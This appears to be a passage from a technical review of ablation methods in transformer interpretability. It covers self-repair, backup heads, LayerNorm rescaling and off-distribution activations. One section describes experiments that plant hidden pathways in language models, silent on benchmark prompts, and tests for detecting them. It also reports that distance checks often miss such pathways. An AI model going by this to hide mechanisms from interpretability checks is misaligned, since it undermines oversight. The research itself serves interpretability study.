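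Li and Janson note that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately in a network trained with dropout, because such a network learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. But dropout also encourages redundancy, so the researcher would be studying a different network from the original.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues did not test zero, mean or resample ablation. They measured three other interventions:

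- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two conditions' average activations. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and the rewritten version takes the original's place. They tested this in the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in the activations to swap between two inputs so that the answer changes as intended. They tested a version called Boundless DAS in a model with 7 billion parameters.

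Grant and colleagues used the Earth Mover's Distance to measure how far the activations moved. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three interventions, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other, even when the interventions produced the intended behaviour. Grant and colleagues stress that this distance alone does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

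If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, a change v to that input has no effect on the result when Wv = 0, so the change is harmless. A layer may also respond only to the sign of a value, in which case its size doesn't matter. But whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change may leave the model's final answer the same and still alter how the layers in between compute it, which is a particular problem for self-repair research because its claims are about those layers.

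Grant and colleagues build a small network to show how pernicious divergence can activate a hidden pathway, one that natural inputs leave inactive. The network has four inputs and three units, and a positive total means class A. The third unit fires only when the first two inputs add up to more than the last two. The natural states are as follows.

| State | Inputs | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
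| Class A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the model now answers A. But the total of 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit, which never fires on a natural example of either class, so the model reaches the intended answer through a mechanism it does not otherwise use.

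Mean ablation can switch off natural pathways without opening any hidden ones, as happens in the same network. The average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). None of the three units fires on this average, so the total is 0 and the network does not classify it as A.

A hidden pathway may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the altered state still gives answer A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but gives a third class, C, when it is above 0.75. On natural inputs, the context value would have to reach 1 to produce C. Testing an ablation on one narrow set of prompts could miss this effect.

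Their remedy is to train DAS with a penalty that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the properties the intervention was meant to produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases.

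The penalty does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may remain. It also requires an intervention with trainable parameters, and zero, mean and resample ablation have none. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general tool, a diffusion model that learns the natural distribution of activations and can move an altered activation back towards it. After an ablation, however, this correction might restore the information that the researcher removed, because the surrounding activations nearly determine it.

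### Checking for divergence in practice

The simplest checks compare the altered activation with the original. Cosine similarity compares their directions and is 1 when they point the same way. The norm ratio compares their lengths, which affect the final normalisation. Both are hard to interpret without knowing how much natural activations differ from each other.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of their interventions on activations in Gemma 3 27B with natural variation. The interventions included mean ablation of the whole residual stream at one token position. Cosine similarity to the clean activation stayed above 0.99, and norm ratios were between 0.91 and 1.10. Across 3,000 natural trials, the middle 90% of pairs had cosine similarities from 0.997 to 1.000 and norm ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. They concluded that the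 interventions stayed within natural variation.

The cosine check is weak, however, because activations from different questions are already almost parallel. Suppose that every activation is the sum of a shared part of length 20 and an orthogonal question-specific part of length 1. Two activations whose question-specific parts are orthogonal to each other still have a cosine of 0.9975, so an intervention could replace all the question-specific information and still pass. The 0.99 threshold is also looser than the natural range given alongside it.

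Kumaran and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the position under study with a control position, the token immediately after it. At layer 25, corrupting the answer barely changed the activations at either position, and both had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the clean run. Restoring the clean activation at the position under study recovered 24.3% of the model's lost confidence, while restoring it at the control position recovered none. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the comparison does not rule out a hidden pathway that starts from only one position.

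Other checks measure the distance from a whole set of natural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a value lies from the component's average relative to the usual spread in each direction. The library flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged change harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in scores, and pernicious otherwise.

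Applying this to self-repair could cause three problems. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations from their mean equals their number of dimensions, so typical outputs of a head with 64 dimensions lie about 8 from their mean, and a threshold of 2 would flag most of them. Mean ablation would always pass, even if the component never produces its mean output, because the mean's distance from itself is zero. A strange replacement would count as harmless if the network fully repaired the damage, because the replacement would not affect the score.

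Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation would reveal a mean that lies far from all of them. Checking the component's output alone would not reveal a problem with a resampled output, because that output is itself a natural activation. To find out whether its combination with the surrounding activations is off-distribution, we have to examine them together or examine what happens later in the network.

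### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen tested whether distance can reveal interventions that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every prompt in the benchmark, so the models' answers didn't change, but they could fire when an intervention pushed later activations outside their natural range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

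Liu and Chen scored each test by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. They suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

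Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the model with each later MLP neuron held within the range it shows on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If much of the preference for that answer disappears, the answer depended on neurons outside their natural range. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range.

It did much worse on off-distribution combinations. For these, Liu and Chen spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range. Scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. After they moved the later activations towards nearby natural ones, scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on one Qwen2.5-7B task, but the other Qwen task remained at chance.

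This makes their low figures for unmodified models less reassuring. The same measurement detected 80% to 94% of successes that came from the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. It never flagged full activation patches, their closest intervention to resample ablation, in any unmodified model. But a full patch replaces the entire residual stream at a position, so the activations there all come from the same text, whereas resampling one head mixes activations from two texts at the same position.

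A similar test could help with self-repair. In the two-valued network, capping the later unit's output at its natural maximum of 1 would reduce the self-repair under zero ablation from 3 to 1, so two thirds of the apparent repair depends on output the unit never normally produces. Under resample ablation with a donor value of 2, the unit adds 1, so the cap would change nothing.

Limiting units to their usual range could remove genuine repair, because a real backup may have to exceed that range to replace a missing head. Liu and Chen limited only MLP neurons at the final position, whereas the known backups are attention heads. They also warn that limiting some units can make later ones compensate, so self-repair can affect the test for artifacts too.

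## How much of the apparent repair comes from the final normalisation?

The normalisation factor S, which divides the residual stream before the logits, depends on the whole stream. Replacing one head's output therefore changes S and rescales every other component's contribution. The correct token's logit can recover part of its loss even if every later head and MLP layer writes what it wrote in the clean run. Rushing and Nanda confirmed this by ablating a head while holding all later components at their clean outputs. The change in S alone made a significant difference to the logit.

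Zero, mean and resample ablation change the length of the residual stream vector by different amounts, so the repair that comes from the final normalisation depends directly on the ablation method.

### The normalisation formula

LayerNorm turns a vector x into

γ(x − a)/σ + β,

where a is the average of the vector's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants. RMSNorm is the same without subtracting a. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that researchers can fold everything except the division by σ into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division has to stay because σ differs from input to input. It is the S of the formulas below.

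Take a head with no later head or MLP layer to respond to it. Let R be the final residual stream in the clean run, ΔH the replacement minus the head's original output, and S′ the normalisation factor after the ablation. Leaving out constants,

clean logit = w·R/S

ablated logit = w·(R + ΔH)/S′ = (S/S′) × (w·R/S + w·ΔH/S).

Inside the brackets, w·R/S is the clean logit and w·ΔH/S is ΔDE, the change in the head's direct effect with S held at its clean value. Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

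Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so the repair due to normalisation is

(S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE).

Normalisation rescales the logit that remains after the loss. For example, if the clean logit is 10 and the ablation lowers the head's direct effect by 0.5, normalisation rescales the remaining 9.5.

| S/S′ | Added by rescaling the clean logit | Rescaled loss | Change in logit | Self-repair |
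|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1.06 | 0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 | 0.57 |

At a ratio of 1.02, normalisation offsets more than a third of the loss. Above about 1.053, it offsets the whole loss. At 1.06, the ablation appears to help, even though the head was raising the correct token's logit and no other component has compensated for its removal.

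Such small ratios matter because the logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it. Rushing and Nanda consider a direct effect above 1 significant in many models, while the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more.

Rescaling also widens the gaps between all the tokens' logits in the same proportion, which makes the model more confident but leaves the tokens in the same order. If an ablation has already given a wrong token the highest logit, a smaller S increases that token's lead.

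The size of the effect therefore depends on what the researcher measures. Studies of the IOI task usually measure the difference between two names' logits, and the formula then applies to that difference. In the prompts Gong and colleagues used, the difference averages 2.57 in the clean run, so a ratio of 1.02 adds only about 0.05.

### Why removing a head shrinks the stream

Write the stream as R = B + h, where h is the head's output and B is everything else. Its squared length is

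|R|² = |B|² + 2B·h + |h|².

The squared length of the residual stream is |B|² + 2B·h + |h|², where h is the head's output and B is the rest of the stream. Zero ablation leaves only |B|², so it shortens the stream unless h points against B strongly enough for 2B·h to outweigh |h|². A head whose output is at right angles to B still adds some length, and a head whose output points partly in the same direction as B adds more.

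Rushing and Nanda suggest that agreement is common because components often write correlated outputs. If a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are probably promoting it too. An output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to agree with them, so it doesn't restore the lost length. That loss can be substantial for late heads. Zeroing one head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%, which Rushing and Nanda find unsurprising because the stream's length grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

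An invented example shows how the three ablations can differ. Suppose B has length 20. The head's average output has length 0.5 and points the same way as B. On this token, the head adds another 0.5 in that direction and 2 at right angles to it, so the clean stream has length √(21² + 2²) = 21.10. The donor's deviation from the average is as long as the head's deviation on this token, but lies entirely at right angles to B. The last column again assumes a clean logit of 10 and a fall of 0.5 in the direct effect.

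| Ablation | Length of the stream | S/S′ | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20.00 | 1.055 | +0.02 |
| Mean | 20.50 | 1.029 | −0.22 |
| Resample | 20.60 | 1.024 | −0.27 |

All three ablations remove the part of the head's output that is specific to this token and aligns with the rest of the stream. Zero ablation also removes the average output. Resampling shortens the stream least because the donor's deviation adds back some length, though in the wrong direction. The order could change for another head. For example, mean ablation could shorten the stream more than zero ablation if the average output pointed against B.

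### The three ablations on the same head

To isolate this effect, Rushing and Nanda used Pythia-160M, a parallel-attention model. In each layer, the attention heads and the MLP receive the same input from the residual stream, and their outputs are added to it together. The last MLP therefore doesn't receive the last heads' output, so only the final normalisation can respond to it. In GPT-2, the last MLP comes after the last heads, so it could respond too.

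They ablated one last-layer head on a million tokens of The Pile and kept the 2% of tokens on which the head had the highest direct effect. S/S′ was above one, meaning that normalisation amplified the remaining logits, on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. These percentages don't measure how large the amplification was.

Zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing positively to it. The 1.06 row of the first table shows this effect, and in this model no later component could have caused it.

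In GPT-2 Small, Rushing and Nanda found one last-layer head for which zero ablation changed the normalisation factor much more than mean or resample ablation did, and another for which all three changed it by similar amounts. The second result would make sense if that head's average output adds little to the stream's length and most of the change comes from losing the output's alignment with the stream on the particular token. Rushing and Nanda chose both heads as clear examples of the effect, so the heads may not be typical.

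The resampling result also shows that this kind of repair does not require an off-distribution value. The stream's new length may be ordinary too. Kumaran and colleagues found natural variation of about 10%, so a check on length alone would probably not flag a stream that had shrunk by 2%.

### The 30% estimate

For heads in earlier layers, other components can respond as well. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. They computed every direct effect with the clean S, so the rest also includes the rescaling of the later components' changes.

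They then estimated the size of the normalisation part across several models, using resample ablation and the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. For each token, they divided the normalisation part by the head's clean direct effect and clipped the result to between 0% and 100%. They then averaged these results, and in many layers the average was around 30%.

Rushing and Nanda's figure of up to around 30% is a share of the direct effect, although they also describe it as a share of the self-repair. The two shares can differ widely. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and later changes restore 0.3, including 0.15 from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

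Clipping the percentages makes the average harder to interpret. Suppose the normalisation part is 110% of the direct effect on three of ten tokens and −60% on the other seven. The clipped average is 30%, while the unclipped average is −9%. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their figure could partly mean that normalisation supplies more than the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. They clipped because many direct effects are close to zero, and dividing by them gives extreme values that dominate the average.

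The choice of tokens probably also raises the estimate, because when a head has a high direct effect, its output is more likely to align with the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda present the 30% as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

Baroni and colleagues measured the effect of S for all heads in GPT-2 Small, without selecting tokens by direct effect. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream and computed the correct token's logit with S recalculated and with S held fixed. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two estimates of a head's effect differed by 49% of the average effect size, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. This figure ignores sign, so it includes cases where the change in S increases the drop in the logit as well as cases where it reduces it. In a version of the model they fine-tuned to work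 without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

Baroni and colleagues also include the change in S in the direct effect, whereas Rushing and Nanda hold S fixed. Under the definition that includes S, ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M produces no self-repair, because the rescaling is part of the head's direct effect. Whether to call the rescaling repair is partly a matter of definition, but anyone who compares a fixed-S direct effect with the result of an ablation has to account for it.

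### Freezing the normalisation factors

A researcher can block this effect by recording the normalisation factors in the clean run and reusing them in the ablated run. Gong and colleagues did this for every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small, after zeroing the three main heads that copy the right name in the IOI task. As a check, they reused the recorded values without ablating anything and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

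Each remaining head is scored by its growth, which is how much more its removal changes the output once the three main heads are gone. The eight documented backup heads had an average growth of 0.076 with normalisation running as usual and 0.062 with the normalisation factors frozen, about 80% as much. Freezing the factors lowered average growth among the other heads from roughly zero to −0.030, so rescaling had been making unrelated heads look more important than they were. The score squares the change in the logits, so amplifying a head's effect by 5% raises its score by about 10%.

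With the factors frozen, the backups were easier to pick out. The chance that a randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head rose from 94% to 98%.

The size of the repair in this task also rules out normalisation as the main cause. The three heads directly supplied 2.52 of the 2.57 difference between the two names' logits, yet removing them lowered the difference only to 2.29. Normalisation can only rescale the remaining 0.05, so S would have had to shrink about fortyfold to produce 2.29.

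#### Limits of freezing as a control

Freezing can remove real computation along with the artifact, because some neurons work mainly by changing S. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which barely affect the logits directly but change the length of the stream and so the model's confidence. When the researchers mean-ablated each neuron, letting S vary substantially changed the measured effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Baroni and colleagues found that mean-ablating three such neurons increased GPT-2 Medium's prediction error but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. If neurons like these responded to the loss of a head, Rushing and Nanda's calculation would count any change they made to S as repair by normalisation, although an active component had caused it.

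Freezing the LayerNorm factor can also give later layers inputs of an unusual size. LayerNorm normally keeps the size roughly constant, but if an ablation shortens the residual stream by 5% and the factor stays fixed, those inputs are 5% smaller than usual.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that zeroed four very large coordinates at the inputs to certain attention layers and compared ordinary normalisation with a frozen normalisation factor. Freezing the factor raised the smaller model's average score on four benchmarks from 4.49% to 15.23%, but lowered the larger model's from 28.91% to 22.27%. Ordinary rescaling therefore worsened the damage in the smaller model and partly offset it in the larger one. The experiment tested normalisation inside the network, not the final step, but it shows that researchers cannot assume S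 always hides damage.

Gradient-based methods raise the same issue, because they estimate a component's importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes, without running a separate ablation. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) treat S as a constant so that rescaling does not make components look less important. To test this, they scored how far a model's prediction fell when they removed the input words that the method ranked highest. For Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the score was 0.69 with S held constant and 0.36 without. But for Qwen2.5-3B, the score was the same or higher on all six datasets when S was not held constant.

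Even when the final normalisation is successfully frozen, another passive source of compensation remains. Each head's attention weights across token positions add up to one. Edin and colleagues give an example in which two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and carry identical information. Suppressing one position moves all the weight to the other, and the head's output doesn't change. They found this pattern in every input they tested. The repair that remains under frozen normalisation may therefore not come from dedicated backups.

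### The 4.5% result

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether normalisation could explain the responses they found in models judging statements true or false. They changed the values of one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict, then measured how the contributions of later neurons changed. They shifted each value towards the neuron's value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, sometimes by up to four times the difference between the two values.

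If only the normalisation factor changed, that change would multiply every later contribution by the same number, g = S/S′. The contribution of a neuron that contributed E in the clean run would then change by (g − 1) × E.

One later neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −2.86 to the correct verdict on true statements, meaning it pushed against the right answer. At the largest replacement, the rescaling factor g was 0.890, so rescaling alone would change the contribution by (0.890 − 1) × (−2.86) = +0.31. The contribution rose by 6.94, so rescaling accounts for 4.5% of the change.

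This was the highest share in twelve comparisons, which covered three neurons from three models. In six of them, rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction. When the replacement was the value from the matched statement itself, the share never exceeded 0.6%. All three neurons also went from opposing the right answer to supporting it when the replacement was large enough. Rescaling cannot explain this, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number cannot change its sign.

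However, these interventions do not shorten the stream as deletion tends to. Swapping in an opposite value first cancels part of the stream, but a large enough replacement adds more length than it removes, which is why g fell below one in the Qwen example. Ahmad and colleagues caution that their result does not apply to ablations that delete a component, for which they would still freeze S as a control.

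### Why the percentages differ

| Source | Intervention | Result | What the percentage describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample one head | About 30% | Normalisation's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, clipped and averaged |
| Baroni and colleagues | Subtract one head from the final stream | 49% | Average error from holding S fixed, relative to the average effect and ignoring sign |
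| Gong and colleagues | Zero three heads | About 80% | Backup heads' growth that remains when all normalisation factors are frozen |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap or overshoot one or two neurons | At most 4.5% | Change in one later neuron's contribution that rescaling could explain |

The results from Gong and colleagues and from Ahmad and colleagues are compatible with the 30% estimate, because Rushing and Nanda measured the effect of rescaling on the whole logit, while the other two groups examined individual components. With a logit of 10 and a ratio of 1.02, rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit, but only 0.01 of this comes from a component that contributes 0.5. Normalisation can therefore account for much of the total repair but almost none of a particular backup component's response.

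If a later head's contribution rises from 0 to 0.5, a 2% change in S cannot be the reason. But if all a researcher knows is that the logit fell less than expected, S could be responsible for a large part of the difference. Checking this doesn't require another run. For a head in any layer, the part due to the final normalisation is

ablated logit × (1 − S′/S).

In the example with a ratio of 1.02, this is 9.69 × 0.0196 = 0.19, which is all of the repair. Subtracting it also leaves the normalisation inside the network running as usual, so later heads and MLP layers receive inputs of their normal size.

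## Does compensation remain under resample ablation?

The early studies found self-repair using mean and resample ablation, so it cannot be only a reaction to zeros. Wang and colleagues first saw backup heads under mean ablation. Both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation to show that compensation extends well beyond the task Wang and colleagues studied. Zero ablation is the main method only in some later work, such as the 2026 studies by Gong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues.

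| Study | Model | Components replaced | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Three name-copying heads together | Average over sentences with three different names |
| McGrath and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model | One attention or MLP layer | Outputs on 15 other factual prompts |
| Rushing and Nanda | Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models | One attention head | Output on unrelated text |
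| Gong and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 small | Three name-copying heads together | Zeros |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models, among others | Growing sets of name-retrieving heads | Zeros |

Even Wang and colleagues relied partly on resampling. They replaced the outputs of the name-copying heads with averages. But to find which heads had compensated, they replaced each remaining head's output with its output on a matched sentence about three other people, and let this change reach the logits only along paths that avoid other heads.

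### The Hydra effect study

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model that follows the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. It was trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues made 1,209 prompts like the earlier one about Honus Wagner by leaving the answer off factual statements from the Counterfact dataset. They tracked the logit of the token that the model ranked highest in the clean run, which is normally the right answer on these prompts.

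For each prompt, they recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer at the final position. They then replaced one layer's output at that position with its output on another prompt from the dataset, let the later layers recompute, and recorded all the direct effects again. They did this with 15 replacement prompts for each original prompt and averaged the results. The replacement cannot affect earlier layers, and the replaced layer's own direct effect falls to roughly zero on average. Any other change in the direct effects is therefore a response by a later layer.

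The sum of these responses is the compensatory effect:

CE = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers),

where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the clean run. Each MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number, so the sum for an ablated attention layer includes that MLP layer. By this definition the earlier layers' direct effects stay exactly as they were, so repair by the final normalisation does not count towards the compensatory effect.

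In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the top token's logit than it had in the clean run, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this increase the Hydra effect. Many of the late MLP layers had lowered the top token's logit in the clean run, and they lowered it less after the replacement, a change called the weakening of erasure.

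McGrath and colleagues described such examples as largely anecdotal, so they repeated the measurement for every layer on every prompt.

#### The 92% and the 70%

For each attention layer, they plotted one point per prompt, with the layer's direct effect in the clean run on one axis and the compensatory effect on the other, and fitted a straight line. The share of variance the line explains indicates how closely the compensatory effect follows the size of the lost direct effect across prompts, and the slope indicates how much of that lost effect is made up.

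The percentage of variance explained by a fitted line can be very different from the fraction of the lost logits that later layers restore. Suppose a layer contributes 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts, and later layers restore 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 after it is ablated. A line fitted to these points explains 100% of the variance, but the later layers restore only a fifth of the lost logits.

The variance explained peaked at 92%, at layer 23. This means that the response at that layer was very regular, not that later layers restored 92% of what the layer had contributed. McGrath and colleagues put the amount restored at about 70% for the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At that rate, if a layer contributing 2 logits loses its output, later layers supply 1.4 and the logit falls by 0.6. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation in those layers was incomplete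 on average.

Neither number is very informative for the earliest or the last layers. Replacing an early layer often did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so there was hardly any direct loss for later layers to make up. The last layers have few or no layers after them that could compensate. The compensatory effect also measures only contributions to the logit. If attention layer 20 also restored information that later layers needed, the formula would not show this separately. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility and note that testing it would require ablating several layers together.

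#### From attention to MLP layers

The source of the response changes with depth. When McGrath and colleagues replaced earlier layers, changes in later attention layers made up much more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response tracked the loss considerably better than the attention response, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had been erasing.

The 92% therefore comes far more from weaker erasure than from attention layers taking over for each other, so it is weak evidence that another layer can do the ablated layer's job.

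Weaker erasure is also easier to explain without any malfunction. Suppose an MLP layer lowers a token's logit in proportion to how strongly the earlier layers have raised it. When they raise it only a little, the MLP layer would lower it only a little. This would happen both on an ordinary prompt and after an ablation, so the explanation requires no unusual pathway. The rise in attention layer 20 needs more explanation, because the layer contributed more than it had on the intact prompt. McGrath and colleagues did not test whether its new output lay within the range it produces on real text.

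They describe the effects as approximately linear when compared across prompts. This does not establish that later layers respond linearly to different replacement values on a single prompt, so mean ablation might still give a different amount of repair.

### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues left open how often the effect occurs across all the text a model is trained on, rather than on factual prompts alone. To study this, Rushing and Nanda replaced one attention head at a time instead of a whole layer, and took both the inputs and the donors from The Pile. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, and fewer for other models, such as Llama-7B.

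For each head in Pythia-1B, the average direct effect was compared with the average change in the correct token's logit when the head's output was replaced. Without any repair, removing a head with an average direct effect of 0.1 should lower the logit by about 0.1. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. Llama-7B, Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Medium also had such heads.

Most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens is not very informative about a head's function. Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. On these tokens, self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of every model, though the amount varied a lot between heads. Selecting these tokens makes it more likely that the response relates to the head's main function and is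 not just noise, but it also means that the result describes the head at its most active.

The repair was also incomplete. Removing a head that underwent repair still usually left a small but noticeable fall in the logit.

#### Variation between tokens

Single heads gave no cleaner results than whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had expected them to, because replacing a layer might be too drastic a change. They picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Two of the heads underwent repair on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. Repair was far smaller than the head's direct effect on some tokens and larger on others, where the correct token's logit rose after the removal of a head that had been supporting it.

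The other two heads showed no clear correlation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. One of them, in layer 20, often has a large direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate for its loss almost completely. Complete repair would remove the correlation, because the logit would stay the same no matter how much the head had contributed. But enough noise would also remove it, so the missing correlation is weak evidence for complete repair.

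They conclude that a simple rule, such as 70% repair for all heads in late layers, is "immediately falsified". The 70% in the Hydra effect study is consistent with this, because it is an average for whole layers on one kind of prompt. But nobody can use that average to work out a head's true importance on a particular token from the damage caused by removing the head.

Some of the variation may come from the donor texts, since Rushing and Nanda describe using a single other text for each replacement, not an average over many. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, no later component responds, and the head's output on the donor text contributes 0.2 to the correct token. The logit falls by 0.3, and the head appears 40% repaired on a plot against the original direct effect. If the output on the donor text contributes −0.2 instead, the logit falls by 0.7, and the removal appears to have caused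 further damage downstream.

The self-repair formula corrects for this, but the plots for individual tokens do not. The problem should be small for most heads, though it may matter on particular tokens. The donor may also affect later components in ways the formula cannot correct for. Repeating the measurement on the same tokens with many donors would show how much of the variation comes from the network rather than from the choice of donor.

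#### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons. They use the term "anti-erasure" for a component erasing less because the signal it was erasing is gone. In Pythia-160M, they resample-ablated a head whose output feeds into the final MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token had risen most. This neuron usually pushed against the correct token in the clean run, and pushed less hard after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, so a layer can contain erasing neurons even when its total contribution is positive.

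A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda resampled one late head, they found that on more than 40% of the selected tokens, the neuron that repaired the most compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible changed with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

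Rushing and Nanda's way of choosing neurons probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because looking for the largest rise favours neurons that started low. Among thousands of neurons, the largest rise may also be substantial even if the layer's total hardly changes. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out, but whose absolute values add up to a non-negligible total. They therefore present anti-erasure as one part of the MLP response and do not give its share of the total.

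### What natural replacement values rule out

Compensation appeared under resampling for both layers and heads, and with replacement activations from both the same task and unrelated text. It therefore does not require off-distribution values, which rules out the simplest suspicion, that self-repair happens only because the network receives zeros or averages it never normally encounters.

The replacements can still create off-distribution combinations. McGrath and colleagues replaced a whole layer from a single donor at a time, so the heads in that layer were at least consistent with each other. Rushing and Nanda combined one head's output from an unrelated text with its neighbours' outputs from the original text, and these probably fit together less well.

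Donors from the same task may suppress a backup, while unrelated donors are more likely to conflict with the surrounding activations. Compensation appears with both kinds, so a peculiarity of one kind cannot fully explain it. The comparison is rough because the two studies also differ in their models, components and texts.

The close fit at layer 23 is further evidence against a purely erratic reaction. If the later layers were malfunctioning, they would be unlikely to raise the right token most on the prompts where the replaced layer had supported it most. However, removing a large contribution also changes the residual stream more, so the size of the response might depend on the size of that change rather than on the missing information.

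### Comparisons of all three ablations

Resampling experiments show that compensation can occur with natural values, but not how much larger or smaller the response would have been with zeros or averages. Measuring that difference would require replacing the same component on the same inputs in all three ways and recording the change in every later head and MLP layer. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this, although several come close.

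Rushing and Nanda used all three ablations on the same heads, but only to study the final normalisation. In the clearest of these tests, no later head or MLP layer could respond to the ablation.

Gong and colleagues come closest to comparing how later heads respond under different ablations. For several kinds of replacement, they recomputed each head's growth, which is how much its importance rises when the three name-copying heads are removed. The table gives the probability that a documented backup head scores higher than another head.

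| Replacement | Chance that the backup scores higher |
|---|---|
| Zero | 94.1% |
| Mean | 97.4% |
| Resample | 96.1% |
| Gaussian with matching mean and spread | 96.3% |

The backup heads stand out with every kind of replacement, though slightly less with zeros than with the others. This is good evidence that zero ablation does not create the pattern researchers use to recognise these heads. But the test compares only rankings, so the ranking and the percentages would be the same even if every head's score were ten times larger under zero ablation.

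The test also may not have varied how the three name-copying heads were removed. Gong and colleagues describe resampling the heads they were scoring, but do not explicitly say that they resampled the name-copying heads too. If they still set those three to zero, then zero ablation triggered the compensation in every row of the table.

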